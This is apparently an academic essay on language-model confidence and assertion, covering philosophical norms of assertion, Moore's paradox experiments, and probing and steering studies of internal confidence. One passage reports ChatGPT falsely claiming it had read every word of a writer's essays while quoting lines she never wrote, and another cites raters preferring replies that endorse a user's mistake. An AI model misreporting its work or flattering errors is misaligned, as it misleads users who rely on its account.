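Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. Less compute would be needed if the model could be trained to state the result of the ten runs in a single reply. That training would also teach the model to pass the test used by researchers who check whether a model's wording is faithful by comparing it with sampling frequency.

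Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and registered the plan and success criteria before evaluating the model. At the start, the model stated a confidence near the maximum for 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57.2% of them right. A right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one 55% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance.

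For each of 2,000 other questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted how many were correct. The count set the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten. These targets depend on the temperature. At 0.7, an answer with a probability of 62%, such as Fincher, would appear in about 72% of samples.

The targets also depend on the answer key. If the model names the same wrong director in all ten runs, the sampling frequency for that answer is 100%, but the target is 5%. The targets therefore reflect how often the model is correct, not how often it repeats an answer. Cacioli found that the ten-run count separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 out of 1. But the count already included information about which answers were correct, so this result doesn't show that agreement alone can detect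 errors.

The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn to give wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, the model stated near-maximum confidence even more often, and its confidence no longer separated right from wrong answers (51%, where chance is 50%). Accuracy fell to 49.6%. Under the criteria set in advance, these results meant stopping.

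Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do. This time a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one 77% of the time. A copy trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at chance, so the improvement didn't come merely from practising the format. Answer accuracy still fell, to 49.7%.

Even this version hardly stated a frequency, since on 1,000 test questions it gave 5% for 494 answers and 95% for 498. Both numbers were too extreme, as about 22% of the answers marked 5% were right and 77% of those marked 95%. The training data may explain this. The model had got either none or all of its ten answers right on 85% of the training questions, so it had few examples from which to learn when to say 40% or 60%. The experiment used one model and one training run for each condition, and Cacioli treats the rescue as exploratory.

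*ConfTuner* (2025) trains stated confidence without using repeated runs as the target. It calculates a Brier penalty from the probabilities the model assigns to different confidence numbers and whether the answer was right. If two-thirds of answers of a certain kind are correct, the model should learn to state 67% for them, even if it would give the same answer in every run.

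## Can a language model assert something, and by what norm?

Most users ask a model a question once and see one sentence, such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which they normally take as an assertion. Philosophers disagree about what entitles a speaker to assert something, and about whether a language model can assert anything.

### What a speaker needs

The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's *knowledge norm*, under which you should assert something only if you know it. Williamson thinks this rule is part of what assertion is, just as the rules of chess are part of what chess is. People who break it are still asserting, but without the authority to do so, like someone who gives an order without being in command.

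The evidence set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes mostly from conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowledge. If you ask people whether John is in his office and they have no idea, they usually answer "I don't know", although the question was about John. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true.

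Other philosophers find the knowledge norm too demanding. Weiner's *truth norm* requires only that the assertion be true, which allows predictions that turn out right even if the speaker couldn't have known. Lackey requires that the statement be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Someone who recognises strong evidence for a claim, but fails to believe it for reasons unrelated to the evidence, can still properly assert it. Stanley's *certainty norm* instead requires the speaker to be certain.

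A lottery example shows how these norms differ. Suppose a fair lottery has 2,000 tickets and one winner, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. The owner of one ticket says, "My ticket didn't win." The statement has a 99.95% chance of being true.

| Norm | If the ticket lost | If the ticket won |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Williamson) | Improper | Improper |
| Truth (Weiner) | Proper | Improper |
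| Reasonable to believe (Lackey) | Proper | Proper |
| Certainty (Stanley) | Improper | Improper |

Many people find the sentence inappropriate and also think that the owner doesn't know her ticket lost, however unlikely it was to win. Under the knowledge norm, the second judgment explains the first. Weiner and Lackey need a different explanation for the first.

The example makes it hard to turn the knowledge norm into a confidence threshold. Suppose a newspaper misprints one lottery result in 1,000. Someone who reads there that her ticket lost has a 99.9% chance of being right, slightly less than the owner who relied on the odds. Yet most people would say that the reader knows her ticket lost and the owner who relied on the odds doesn't. If that is correct, a model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold can follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed,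 but it might not follow the knowledge norm. To do that reliably, it would also need to distinguish kinds of evidence.

### Is assertion weak?

Most of these proposals assume that a speaker needs strong grounds. Mandelkern and Dorst argue in *Assertion is Weak* (2022) that people often properly assert things they don't know, and even things they think are probably false.

In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, Miriam has one ticket in a 2,000-ticket lottery and says she entered it instead of saving for retirement. Before the draw, her friend Lucy replies, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This sounds reasonable, although Lucy has only the odds to go on. In another example, Liam thinks there's a 55% chance that John will bring Indian takeout and tells a friend, "He'll bring Indian." Mandelkern and Dorst even accept "It'll be Claire" as an answer to who will win a lottery in which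 Claire holds a quarter of the tickets and everyone else has one each.

They also show how to construct more examples. Suppose ninety-eight people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and someone asks how many guests will come. "Ninety-eight" is a normal answer, but if each guest independently has a 1% chance of not coming, the probability that all of them come is only $0.99^{98} \approx 0.37$.

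One objection is that these speakers are predicting or guessing, and that assertion proper is stronger. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that this makes the strong norm true by definition unless the objector can distinguish assertions from guesses without mentioning their norms. Some of their cases do seem to allow that distinction. A game-show contestant admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began, the host tells her to guess, and she says "The war started in 1760". The host's request makes clear to everyone that her answer is a guess. "He'll bring Indian" is a better example for their view because nobody has asked Liam to guess.

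They themselves propose that people should say what they believe, where belief can be weak and involves the same trade-off between accuracy and informativeness as guessing. The standard varies with context and is usually low for questions about the future, where everyone knows that certainty is impossible. So even their view doesn't automatically permit a model to answer "David Fincher" without qualification when its grounds support only 62% confidence. A user who asks about a film's credits expects an answer that someone could look up, and may not know that this one is in doubt.

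Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, questions whether assertion needs a special norm. On his account, people who sincerely assert something are acting on a belief, and nobody should act on a belief that is badly supported or otherwise defective as a belief. The lottery ticket owner who says, before the announcement, that her ticket lost may be breaking this general rule. If so, she would be open to the same criticism for tearing up the ticket then.

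Greenberg leaves open what makes a belief faulty, so philosophers can continue their debate about knowledge, truth and justification as a debate about faulty belief. His account applies only to speakers who act on beliefs. If a language model has no beliefs, the rule doesn't apply to it, but it still applies to a user who repeats the model's answer, because she acts on her own belief that the answer is right.

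### Who can be held to a norm?

A thermometer can be wrong without asserting anything. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two conditions that a system must meet to make assertions. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it deals with must also be able to *sanction* it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

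A base model, which has only been through pretraining, fails the first condition. The function of its outputs is to be probable continuations of text. If it continues a report of a coin toss with "heads" because writers usually do, the output serves that function even if the coin landed tails.

An assistant tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may meet the condition, because its training selects outputs for being true. The case is less clear for an assistant tuned on human preferences. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite research in which raters often preferred a convincing reply that supported a user's mistake over one that corrected it. So whether an assistant's outputs have a descriptive function depends on what its developers rewarded.

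Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that Butlin and Viebahn's account of sanction has three conditions. People who deal with the speaker must keep track of its credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. A tuned assistant meets the first condition, since users can notice how reliable it is. It may meet the second, because human ratings of its answers shaped its behaviour during training. Butlin and Viebahn think it fails the third.

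They illustrate the need for the third part with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. People are tracking its credibility and it responds, but it still doesn't seem to be asserting that the room is at 20 degrees, and nothing bad has happened to it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

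Williams and Bayne think there is also a serious case that chatbots do assert. Chatbots switch between apparent claims, questions, warnings and fiction, and people worry about a false sentence in an answer but not in a story. Chatbots also defend their claims, give reasons and retract mistakes, as people expect assertors to do. Williams and Bayne therefore place them at the edge of the category, as *proto-assertors*, comparing them to children who are still learning to assert.

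Someone else may also be asserting something through the machine. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and when she asks for it, she is making his request. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems for *proxy assertions* of this kind. If an airline's chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy, the airline would clearly be responsible. But no company decided to claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and Williams and Bayne object that in a typical chat, no one clearly fills the father's role.

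Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, concludes that proxies can't close this gap and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. We must then either deny that chatbots speak or broaden the notion of responsibility. If we deny that they speak, we could still judge their answers. If an assistant's outputs have a descriptive function, a false output fails at that function even when nobody is to blame.

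### Do the words mean anything?

All of this assumes that the assistant's sentence means that Fincher directed the film. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would call her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. So what she said depends on what she intended. They extend the point to all words, because marks on a page have no meaning of their own and could be interpreted in infinitely many possible languages.

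The intentions needn't be conscious thoughts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count it as an implicit intention if Sita's concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". They argue that models lack even this, for several reasons:

- Models process tokens, which often don't correspond to words or meaningful parts of words.
- A model gives the letters "bat" the same numerical code whether they refer to an animal or to sports equipment.
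- A network of the same type could be trained on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language.
- From start to finish, training teaches the model only to predict tokens.
- Sampling can produce inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses among different ways to express one belief.

Some of these reasons are weak. A token's code is the same only at the input. The network then combines it with information from the surrounding tokens, so "bat" has different internal representations in a text about caves and one about cricket. The point about training resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The point about sampling doesn't apply when a model gives the same answer to a question in every run. But these replies show only that the argument fails to rule out intentions, since a model could have a distinct internal representation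 of the animal without intending to talk about it.

The first premise is also disputed. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can keep its reference because of its history. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. She knows nothing else about Peano, but she has said something false about him, because she got his name from people who used it for him. A model also gets its words from people who used them meaningfully. Following Saul Kripke, Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) defends the view that intentions may be just one of several routes to meaning, but accepts that the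 view needs much more work, particularly for words such as "this", whose reference depends on context.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar". On their view, a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it. They describe a 2025 chat in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It said it had read every word, but it quoted lines she had never written. Calling the quotations fabricated presupposes that the words have their usual meaning. An output has to mean something before it can be false, so calling it meaningful does not praise it.

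Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept the complaint about ChatGPT because they think readers supply a meaning themselves. If an ant left a trail in the sand in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader would automatically read it as a sentence, in effect pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call the result *ersatz meaning* and use it to explain how people learn from models. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and more likely to teach her something. She can learn a fact about bats this way, though not from anyone's testimony. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also appeals to make-believe and connects learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments.

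Ersatz meaning is enough for checking a model's calibration, which only requires that readers interpret "95%" in the usual way. Whether a model can assert anything matters more for trust. If nobody has asserted a claim, a user has no speaker's word to rely on and can only go by the system's track record or check the claim herself.

### Three readings of "70% likely"

Even if a model can assert things, or readers treat it as if it could, it is unclear what the model asserts with "It is 70% likely that Fincher directed *Fight Club*". The sentence has at least three readings.

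A stated confidence of 70% that Fincher directed the film can be a *graded endorsement*, a hedged commitment to the claim that he did. Like an estimate of the claim's truth-value, it can only be more or less accurate. Under the logarithmic score with base-2 logarithms, its penalty is $-\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.51$ if he directed the film and $-\log_2 0.3 \approx 1.74$ if he didn't.

Moss (2018), in the book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, argues that the sentence can be a full assertion with an unusual content. Most theories treat what people assert as a proposition, something true or false about the world. Moss thinks that people can also assert *probabilistic contents*. Here the content is the set of all probability distributions that give the statement $p$ a probability of 0.7:

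$$\{\mu : \mu(p) = 0.7\}$$

Believing this content means having a credence of 0.7 in $p$, and Moss holds that such a credence can be knowledge, just as a full belief can. Under a knowledge norm, the assertion is therefore improper if the speaker's credence isn't knowledge, for instance because her evidence clearly supports 0.9.

Finally, the sentence can be a *report about the speaker*, meaning that her credence is 0.7. This is an ordinary proposition that is false if her credence is something else, and the film's credits don't affect whether it is true. In another version of this reading, the sentence is a report about what her evidence supports.

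Suppose Fincher did direct the film, and consider three speakers who all say "70%":

| Speaker | Graded endorsement | Probabilistic content | Report of credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.7, which her evidence supports | Penalty 0.51 | Can be knowledge | True |
| Credence 0.7, but her evidence supports 0.9 | Penalty 0.51 | Not knowledge | True |
| Credence 0.9, which her evidence supports | Penalty 0.51 | Not something she believes | False |

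The penalty is the same in every row because it depends only on the number and the outcome. The last column applies to a language model only if the model has a credence to report, which nobody can take for granted.

One argument against the report reading comes from how people disagree. A criminal in Paris says it is unlikely that James Bond is in London. An eavesdropper in London answers "No it's not", because she has good evidence that Bond is there. If the criminal were only describing his own evidence, she would have no reason to contradict him. Moss takes cases like this to support probabilistic contents.

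*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, a self-described unfinished note, replies that the example works only because "unlikely" suggests that Bond isn't in London, and the eavesdropper is denying that. If the criminal had said "It's 0.1 likely", the note argues, "No it's not" would sound wrong, because a 10% chance allows for Bond being there. "That's inaccurate" would sound fine from someone who knew he was in London. The note concludes that the criminal made a forecast rather than an assertion. But this depends on how particular replies sound, and "No, it's much likelier than that" also seems natural and appears to contradict the 0.1.

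The same note presents a more formal problem for probabilistic knowledge. Either Jones smokes or she doesn't. If she smokes, it isn't 0.6 likely that she smokes. If she doesn't, it isn't 0.6 likely either. So it isn't 0.6 likely that she smokes. The same argument would rule out every probability between 0 and 1, so nobody could know that something is 0.6 likely.

Moss accepts both "if" sentences but rejects the conclusion. On her theory, each "if" sentence concerns the probability on the supposition that Jones smokes, or that she doesn't, while the conclusion concerns the probability without either supposition. The note responds by deriving the conclusion separately in the case where Jones smokes and the case where she doesn't. Moss could reply that these cases aren't exhaustive if "Jones smokes" itself has probabilistic content, since someone with a credence of 0.6 is certain of neither.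 But the note argues that this would make the "if" sentences trivial and undercut much of what she says about knowledge.

The graded endorsement avoids the problem because it never treats "0.6 likely" as true, but a single score can fail to reveal a wrong probability. If someone says that a fair coin is 70% likely to land heads and it does, she gets a penalty of 0.51, lower than the 1 she would have got for an honest "50%". That score alone doesn't show that 70% was wrong. Moss can immediately identify the error, because the speaker didn't know that heads was 70% likely.

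### Flat claims only with a certificate

A machine that can't have knowledge or interests may still need rules about when to produce an unqualified claim. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes such a rule for matters such as public debate, legal status and health. A system may assert or deny something only if it can present a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and citizens can challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". The rule limits what models may output, so it doesn't depend on whether they can assert anything.

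The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that claiming that something exists requires a construction that produces an example. Jülich notes that this is stricter than the norms of Williamson and Lackey, which can allow indirect grounds. It also differs from a confidence threshold. A model with a threshold of 90% could say that the lottery ticket lost, but under a rule like Jülich's it would have to wait for something like the official result.

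In his main fictional example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary behaved corruptly in awarding oil leases. The chatbot's declared standard requires evidence that the secretary held office, awarded the leases on unusually favourable terms and received a benefit worth at least $500,000 in exchange. At first, the records confirm only his office and the leases, and the available valuation puts the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000. The chatbot answers that it isn't entitled to say either that he was corrupt or that he wasn't, and lists the missing evidence.

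A congressional committee then publishes documents and finds that the payments bought the lease terms. The new valuation is between $760,000 and $840,000, so even the lowest figure exceeds the $500,000 threshold. The chatbot can now assert that his conduct meets the standard for serious corruption. A citizen who accepts the committee's findings can still ask why the threshold is $500,000, and the institutions that chose it have to answer.

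A charge of corruption is harder to deny than to assert. One documented exchange is enough to show corruption, but the lack of one doesn't show that no exchange took place. To deny the charge, the system would need grounds that exclude every exchange covered by the standard. Jülich also argues that a system able to give a certified yes or no in every case would amount to a procedure for deciding all such questions. Where no such procedure exists, a system that keeps to the rule can't be guaranteed to answer every time.

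The rule covers some hedged statements too. Jülich points out that "It is likely that he was corrupt" can function as a verdict. So a model couldn't avoid needing a certificate by attaching 70% confidence to an accusation. This fits the graded-endorsement reading, on which the speaker still partly backs the accusation.

Demanding grounds that people can challenge is reasonable for an accusation of corruption, where being right most of the time isn't enough, but it would be excessive for most questions about films. The demand would also be hard to meet, because the system would first have to identify each claim in its own free-form text and match it to a standard. Jülich's framework assumes the system can already do this.

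### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

A typical request for a model's confidence produces a flat answer followed by a number. As one sentence, this might be "Fincher directed it, but I'm only 62% sure", which sounds odd unless the first part is a guess. Mandelkern and Dorst note the same oddness in "John'll bring Indian, but I'm not completely confident that he will". The classic case is *Moore's paradox*, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that the speaker represents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it.

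In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the paradox to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. In each test, an imaginary speaker, Robin, stated one of 200 simple facts, such as "The side gate is closed", and added "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models then judged whether what she said made sense.

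Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, the same order as people in an earlier study. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable. But the models accepted them far more often when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment. With reasoning switched on, this setting raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points for the harmless sentence. It didn't raise acceptance of "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half wasn't on the worksheet. The models' judgments therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the words or only reading them.

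The researchers then gave the models 12 situations and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four things, to test which norm the models predicted she would follow. Two norms permit different assertions when belief and evidence conflict. Suppose Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't stop believing that it isn't. Under a *justification norm*, she may assert only what her evidence supports, such as "It's safe, but I don't believe it is". Under a *belief norm*, she may assert only what she believes, such as "It isn't safe".

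The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the belief norm, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. They expected Robin to say that the skywalk wasn't safe, despite her evidence that it was. With reasoning, the K2 models' answers fit both norms equally well. Hardly any model expected Robin to say what was literally true. In Moore's original case, where it is raining but Robin has no evidence of rain and doesn't believe it is raining, no model expected her to say "It's raining" or the Moorean sentence.

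But the models didn't apply this norm consistently. Zheng and colleagues also gave them Robin's words and asked which situation she was probably in. A listener who relied on the belief norm would rule out the skywalk case after hearing the Moorean sentence, because a speaker who followed that norm would never say it there. Many models' answers still allowed for that case. When the models used reasoning, mismatches of this kind occurred in 27% to 58% of the situations where they were possible, depending on the model family. They were less common without reasoning.

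The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. The Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and applied a remembered rule instead of working out what Robin must believe. They caution that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its judgment, and that larger models may behave differently.

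These are judgments about a human speaker, so they don't show which norm governs the models' own answers. A model could object to Robin's sentence and still give a flat answer at 62% confidence. If it followed the belief norm in its own replies, its flat answers would match whatever it believed, even if the evidence were poor.

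## Does a stated confidence report a state of the model?

A stated confidence of 70% can report a model's credence only if the model has a credence. Researchers have begun to look for one inside the network and to test whether changing what they find also changes the stated confidence.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street defend three claims about research that attributes credences to language models. First, researchers mean these attributions literally. Second, it is plausible, but unproven, that models have credences. Third, even if models do have them, the usual techniques may not measure them accurately, so many published attributions could be false.

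"The model is 75% confident" could be shorthand for a token probability rather than a literal attribution of confidence. Keeling and Street reply that researchers attribute confidence in many kinds of claims, not only claims about which token comes next. The phrase could also refer to any useful number that engineers can get out of the system, regardless of what produces it. But many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, a warning that makes sense only if imitating confidence differs from having it.

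There are two main accounts of what it is to have a credence. On a *behaviourist* account, which is common in economics, credences summarize a person's choices. Savage proved that if someone's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there is exactly one set of probabilities with which she can be described as maximizing expected utility. On this account, those probabilities are her credences, and nothing in her head has to correspond to them. On a *mentalist* account, credences are real mental states that, together with what she wants, cause her choices.

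Keeling and Street think researchers must have the mentalist account in mind. Behaviourists would collect consistent choices, whereas these researchers mostly collect stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated answers. The researchers also hope a model's confidence will reveal something about how it processes a question, which a summary of its choices couldn't do. On the mentalist account, a model's credence would have to play the same role as a human one, but in computer hardware instead of neurons.

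### Why the model's own word doesn't settle it

Keeling and Street set aside models' self-reports as evidence of whether models have credences. Training teaches models to reproduce human language, including remarks like "I'm fairly sure", so a model might produce such remarks whether or not it had credences. Keeling and Street leave open that self-reports could count as evidence under the right conditions, but nobody yet understands those conditions well.

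They find it more promising to ask whether credences, or degrees of confidence, best explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It may do this by having credences about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in language.

Some evidence comes from *probes*, small separate programs that researchers train to predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could detect those desires instead. Even a belief-like label for "true" or "false" wouldn't be a credence unless it came in degrees.

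Even if models have credences, one stated percentage can't establish a model's credence, because another run might produce a different number. But Keeling and Street themselves allow that reports clustered around 95% over many runs might indicate a credence of about 0.95, if the temperature and other settings don't distort them.

Token probabilities raise a different problem because they belong to strings, while credences are about propositions. Researchers need a *bridge principle* to get from one to the other. Suppose someone asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the network gives 50% to "Yes", 12% to other words for yes such as "Sure", 20% to words for no, 12% to "Probably" and 6% to irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider three principles, which give different results here:

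| Bridge principle | Credence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of "Yes" | 50% | It leaves out "Sure", which means the same |
| The total for all words meaning yes | 62% | Yes and no together make only 82% |
| The share of yes in the total for yes and no | 76% | It leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude |

"Probably" is hard to include because the word expresses a degree of confidence, and the probability the model assigns to the word is a separate number. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the two. Any rule for combining them would also have to allow for token probabilities changing when someone rewords the question.

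### A signal that forms before anyone asks

More recently, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked directly at how networks produce the stated number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, they investigated whether a model computes its confidence only on request or beforehand. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then told it to rate its confidence in that answer.

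The network processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations at the line break just after the answer can't depend on the instructions that follow. If they already contain the model's confidence, the model computed it without being asked.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations, a technique called *steering*. They took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it at the line break, which raised the model's rating. Subtracting the difference lowered the rating. Making the same change one token later had no effect.

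They also copied the line break's activations from one question to another. Copying them from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the question and answer the model was rating stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect, so the activations carried some information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

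Next, the researchers blocked connections between parts of the text. The model writes its rating after a final colon. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking its access to the line break changed the rating in up to 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer, store the result at the line break and retrieve it later. Blocking the line break made a difference in this test only with a short prompt, perhaps because with longer instructions the information also travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between.

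The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations that produced the first word of the answer didn't affect the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The ratings were no more accurate than the token probabilities, though. A right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one 71% of the time, and a higher average token probability 75% of the time.

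The researchers found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers. This is good evidence that the model doesn't make up the number when a user asks. But the signal could measure something other than the chance that the answer is right, such as how familiar the topic is.

### Does the signal guide choices?

On the mentalist account, a credence should affect more than what someone says about it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by steering Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. The model abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it abstained less.

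The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the confidence the model required before answering. However, they defined confidence partly by the probability of the abstention option. They built the steering direction from cases where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining and cases where it wasn't. A direction that only made the model less likely to choose "abstain" could have produced much the same result. The experiment shows that internal activity controls abstention but doesn't clearly separate confidence from the decision whether to abstain.

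In another part of the study, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence met a threshold, which they varied. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on this threshold and on its token probabilities, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. The same instructions hardly ever made Gemma abstain, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

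The evidence that stated confidence guides a model's choices is weaker. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ten models could answer or abstain, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for an error. With a penalty of 10, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 91%. On a very hard set of questions, GPT-5-mini's choices were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling models to use their confidence made almost no difference. When the researchers used the models' stated confidence to decide for them when to answer, GPT-5-mini's average score (rescaled for the size of the penalty) rose from −0.54 to −0.09. So its stated confidence was useful for deciding when to answer, but the model didn't use it that way.

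*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence depends more on its commitment to its answer than on whether the answer is correct. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told that a choice would follow. They were then shown their answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

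In eight combinations of model and question set, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 5 to 26 percentage points (median 13). For token probabilities, the median difference was 2 points. Kumaran then removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it was hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. He concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

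That reading is reasonable, but a credence could produce the same pattern. People act on their credences even when these are badly wrong, so an inaccurate credence would also predict choices better than it predicts the truth. To tell a credence from a readiness to commit, one has to change the stakes. A higher penalty should make someone less ready to commit without changing how likely she thinks she is to be right. The models in the penalty study kept stating the same confidence as the penalty rose, as they should if it reported a credence. But they also kept answering, so their readiness to commit may not have changed either.

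### Being right and sounding sure

If a stated confidence reports how likely the model is to be right, it should draw on whatever information the network contains about that likelihood. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found little sign that it does in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

One probe was trained to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that didn't mention confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate. Another probe predicted the percentage the model stated when a prompt asked only how sure it was that it could solve the problem.

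Each probe identifies a direction, which is a pattern of change in the activations that goes with a higher value. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. With thousands of activations, even two random directions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap was about what chance would produce. A comparison of ten directions for each quantity gave a similar result.

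Miao and Ungar could also steer the stated number. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence went from 23% to 99% as they varied the steering strength. They then adjusted the steering for each question so that the stated confidence would match the first probe's prediction. This reduced the calibration error from 15 to 4 percentage points for Llama, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 36 to 11 for Qwen. They call poor stated confidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

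The second half of that phrase overstates the result. The researchers trained the probe on a record of which problems the model had solved, so they supplied some of the knowledge about its chances. The result shows that the network contains information that can be used to predict success, but not that the network uses this information to estimate its chances.

The directions also weren't always independent. When they were calculated a different way, the cosine between them reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to the reasoning, but they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request alone must have caused it.

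Miao and Ungar's results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because the two teams studied different ratings. Miao and Ungar had models predict whether they could solve a problem, while Kumaran and colleagues had them assess an answer they had already given. A person can be bad at predicting whether they will solve a problem but better at judging their answer afterwards.

Other results suggest that the link between internal information and the stated number varies with training. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. But the two ranked right forecasts above wrong ones almost equally well (0.756 and 0.758). The stated probabilities therefore contained about as much information as the probe, but the high ones were too high. Forecasts stated at 93% were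 right 70% of the time. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut Llama-3-8B's overconfidence from 52 to 5 percentage points. The training seems to have improved how the later layers turn internal uncertainty into a number.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that raise confidence in wrong answers. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly but confidently, and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. They selected the cases where the swap sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced which connections accounted for the difference.

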